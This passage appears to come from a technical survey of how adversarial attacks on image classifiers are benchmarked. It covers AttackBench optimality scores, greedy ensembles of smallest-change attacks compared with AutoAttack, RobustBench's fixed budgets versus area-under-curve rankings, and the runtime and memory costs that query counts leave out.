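with both areas taken from 0 to $\epsilon_0$. An attack that finds nothing scores 0, and an attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1. AttackBench then averages the scores over several networks.

Suppose two attacks find these distances for four images that the network classifies correctly:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 0.09 | Score |
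|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0550 | 93% |
| Attack B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.0600 | 80% |
| Best of both | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.0525 | 100% |

The area here is the average distance, with anything above 0.09 counted as 0.09.

A high score can be misleading because one very robust image can inflate it. If the fourth image needed a change of 0.5 in every row, attack A would score 99% and attack B 98%, even though both would be as far behind on the other three images as before.

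### AttackBench's results

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. (They report 815 experiments in total, but these numbers give 650.) They ran each attack with its default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the network counts the queries. After the limit, it returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also stores the best perturbation found.

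Fixed-budget attacks need an extra step, because they don't look for a distance. AttackBench runs them at ten budgets per image, doubling or halving the budget until it has one success and one failure, then narrowing the interval between them. That leaves about 100 steps for each budget. The CIFAR-10 leaders in 2024 were:

| Norm | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | sigma-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
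| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | $\ell_1$-APGD, 90.9% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Auto-PGD, targeted, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

On ImageNet the leaders were the same except in $\ell_1$, where $\ell_1$-APGD beat PDPGD by 98.0% to 97.3%. Auto-PGD does very well for an attack that has to split its queries over ten budgets, so searching with a fixed budget doesn't seem to be a great handicap even when the aim is a small distance. Although the leading attacks formulate the problem differently, they take steps in similar ways. Nearly all of them set the step length separately from the size of the gradient, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

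Differences between implementations of one attack were often larger than differences between attacks. The original $\ell_1$-APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it has tried the smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 36.2% in $\ell_2$ and 39.1% in $\ell_\infty$, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for the version in AdvLib, another library. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while the AdvLib version uses the DLR loss. A reported improvement over Auto-PGD may therefore be due to the default settings of the implementation used in the comparison.

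### Ensembles of smallest-change attacks

Since no single attack in AttackBench scored 100%, combining several should come closer to the best-of-all curve. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of smallest-change attacks in 2026 using a greedy rule, which adds queries where they raise the average optimality score most per query. If 100 more queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.3 points, and 500 more for another would raise it by 1 point, the rule picks the first, because it gains 0.3 points per hundred queries instead of 0.2. This avoids trying every combination but doesn't guarantee the best division. It can also leave out a strong attack. DDN, for example, received no queries in $\ell_2$, although it led AttackBench in that norm.

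Scionis and colleagues chose the divisions on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They saved ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each an extension of the smaller one. AutoAttack returns no distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. This slightly understates AutoAttack wherever its real curve sags below the line. The table counts the held-out networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack:

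| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries | Average lead at standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The last two columns favour AutoAttack because it uses all its computation on one budget, while the ensembles cover the whole curve. In $\ell_\infty$, the two methods are nearly tied by either measure.

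The $\ell_2$ result is clearer, but none of the 13 networks behind it was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. The largest gains, about four to five points, were on three ImageNet networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Four of the 17 networks used to build the ensembles were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks alone, and on those the 12,000-query ensemble and AutoAttack were within 0.1 points of each other at the standard budget.

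Whether these comparisons use equal numbers of queries depends on the network. In $\ell_2$, AutoAttack used more than 4,000 queries per image on seven of the 13 held-out networks and fewer on the other six. The 4,000-query ensemble was at least as strong on all of those seven at the standard budget. In $\ell_1$, AutoAttack never used more than 3,682 queries per image, so the perfect score there took at least three times as many queries as a single AutoAttack evaluation. However, the ensemble's queries produce the whole curve, of which an AutoAttack evaluation gives only one point.

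### One budget or the whole curve

A ranking at one fixed budget is easy to read and keep up to date. Croce and colleagues point out that earlier robustness competitions had a deadline and so captured only the best defences of that moment, whereas an open ranking with a fixed test can compare a new network with one from years before. They evaluate submissions to their ranking, RobustBench, themselves, and if another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, they show both figures. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

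RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget at values from the literature, such as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for CIFAR-10. These are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. At much larger budgets, an attacker could replace the object in the picture, and a changed prediction would no longer be an error.

The ranking of networks depends on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten $\ell_2$ budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$. Some of this movement is probably unimportant, because a few images can change the order when all the accuracies are close to zero.

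Other reversals in ranking are substantial. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy under the 12,000-query ensemble, while one trained against three norms at once kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the second network was more accurate, and the area under its whole accuracy curve was slightly greater.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by that area. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison withstands, and they use these distances to draw the curve of a hypothetical best defence. A network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best defence's curve. The two networks above score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the one that leads by 11 points at the standard budget ranks slightly behind the other on this measure.

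Using the area under the curve avoids choosing a single budget, but it still involves a judgement about how much each distance matters. The area gives equal weight to every distance up to the largest that any network withstands, including distances at which the change may be obvious. A user who cares about small changes would do better to look at the left end of the curve. The strongest practical reason to draw the whole curve may be that it can show accuracy staying flat as the budget grows, which is a warning sign of a failing attack and can't be seen at a single budget.

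Comparing curves can also save queries. More queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, there is little reason to continue the attack. In one such case, Scionis and colleagues conclude that the new network is less robust at every budget. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack might lower it further.

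### Work that a query count leaves out

For ordinary attacks on pixels, the number of queries tracks running time fairly well. Melis and colleagues found that a query by Square Attack, which makes no backward passes, took 9% to 28% less time than one by targeted Auto-PGD on the three robust networks.

How the code handles batches can matter far more. AttackBench includes AdvLib's version of PGD and, from the Foolbox library, BIM, an earlier form of the same iterated sign step. Both used about 1,990 queries per image in $\ell_\infty$, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. When the attacks processed one image at a time, both took about 10 seconds. BIM was probably slower in batches because the search over budgets needs a different budget for each image, and only AdvLib allows different budgets within a batch.

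A query count leaves out the computation spent on projections. The capped $\ell_1$ attacks of Shirian and colleagues solve for the right shrinkage by bisection after every update, which requires no passes through the network and adds little work. By contrast, projected Sinkhorn takes minutes per batch, and an attack that finds its transport plan with fewer queries may still take longer overall. Memory limits can rule out a method altogether, as with a full coupling for an ImageNet photograph or the untargeted version of FAB.

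An evaluator therefore needs to measure running time and peak memory as well as queries, all on the same machine. The times in this section come from three different graphics processors or clusters of them, so they can be compared within a study but not between studies. The evaluator also needs to count preparation. Scionis and colleagues had to run every attack in full on the reference networks before they could divide their queries, and the 12,000-query limit doesn't include those runs.

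### The best attack found is not the best attack possible

Adding a stronger attack to a best-of-all curve can lower the scores of all the others, so Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed set of reference results for later comparisons. The set contains only gradient-based attacks, and they caution that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack keeps an advantage against those defences because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

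Even a large and varied set of attacks can miss the same perturbations. On one small MNIST network, exact solvers found $\ell_\infty$ perturbations about 12% smaller than those from a strong gradient attack. If the true smallest perturbations for the four images in the worked example were also 12% below the best ones found, attack A would still score 93% and attack B 80%.
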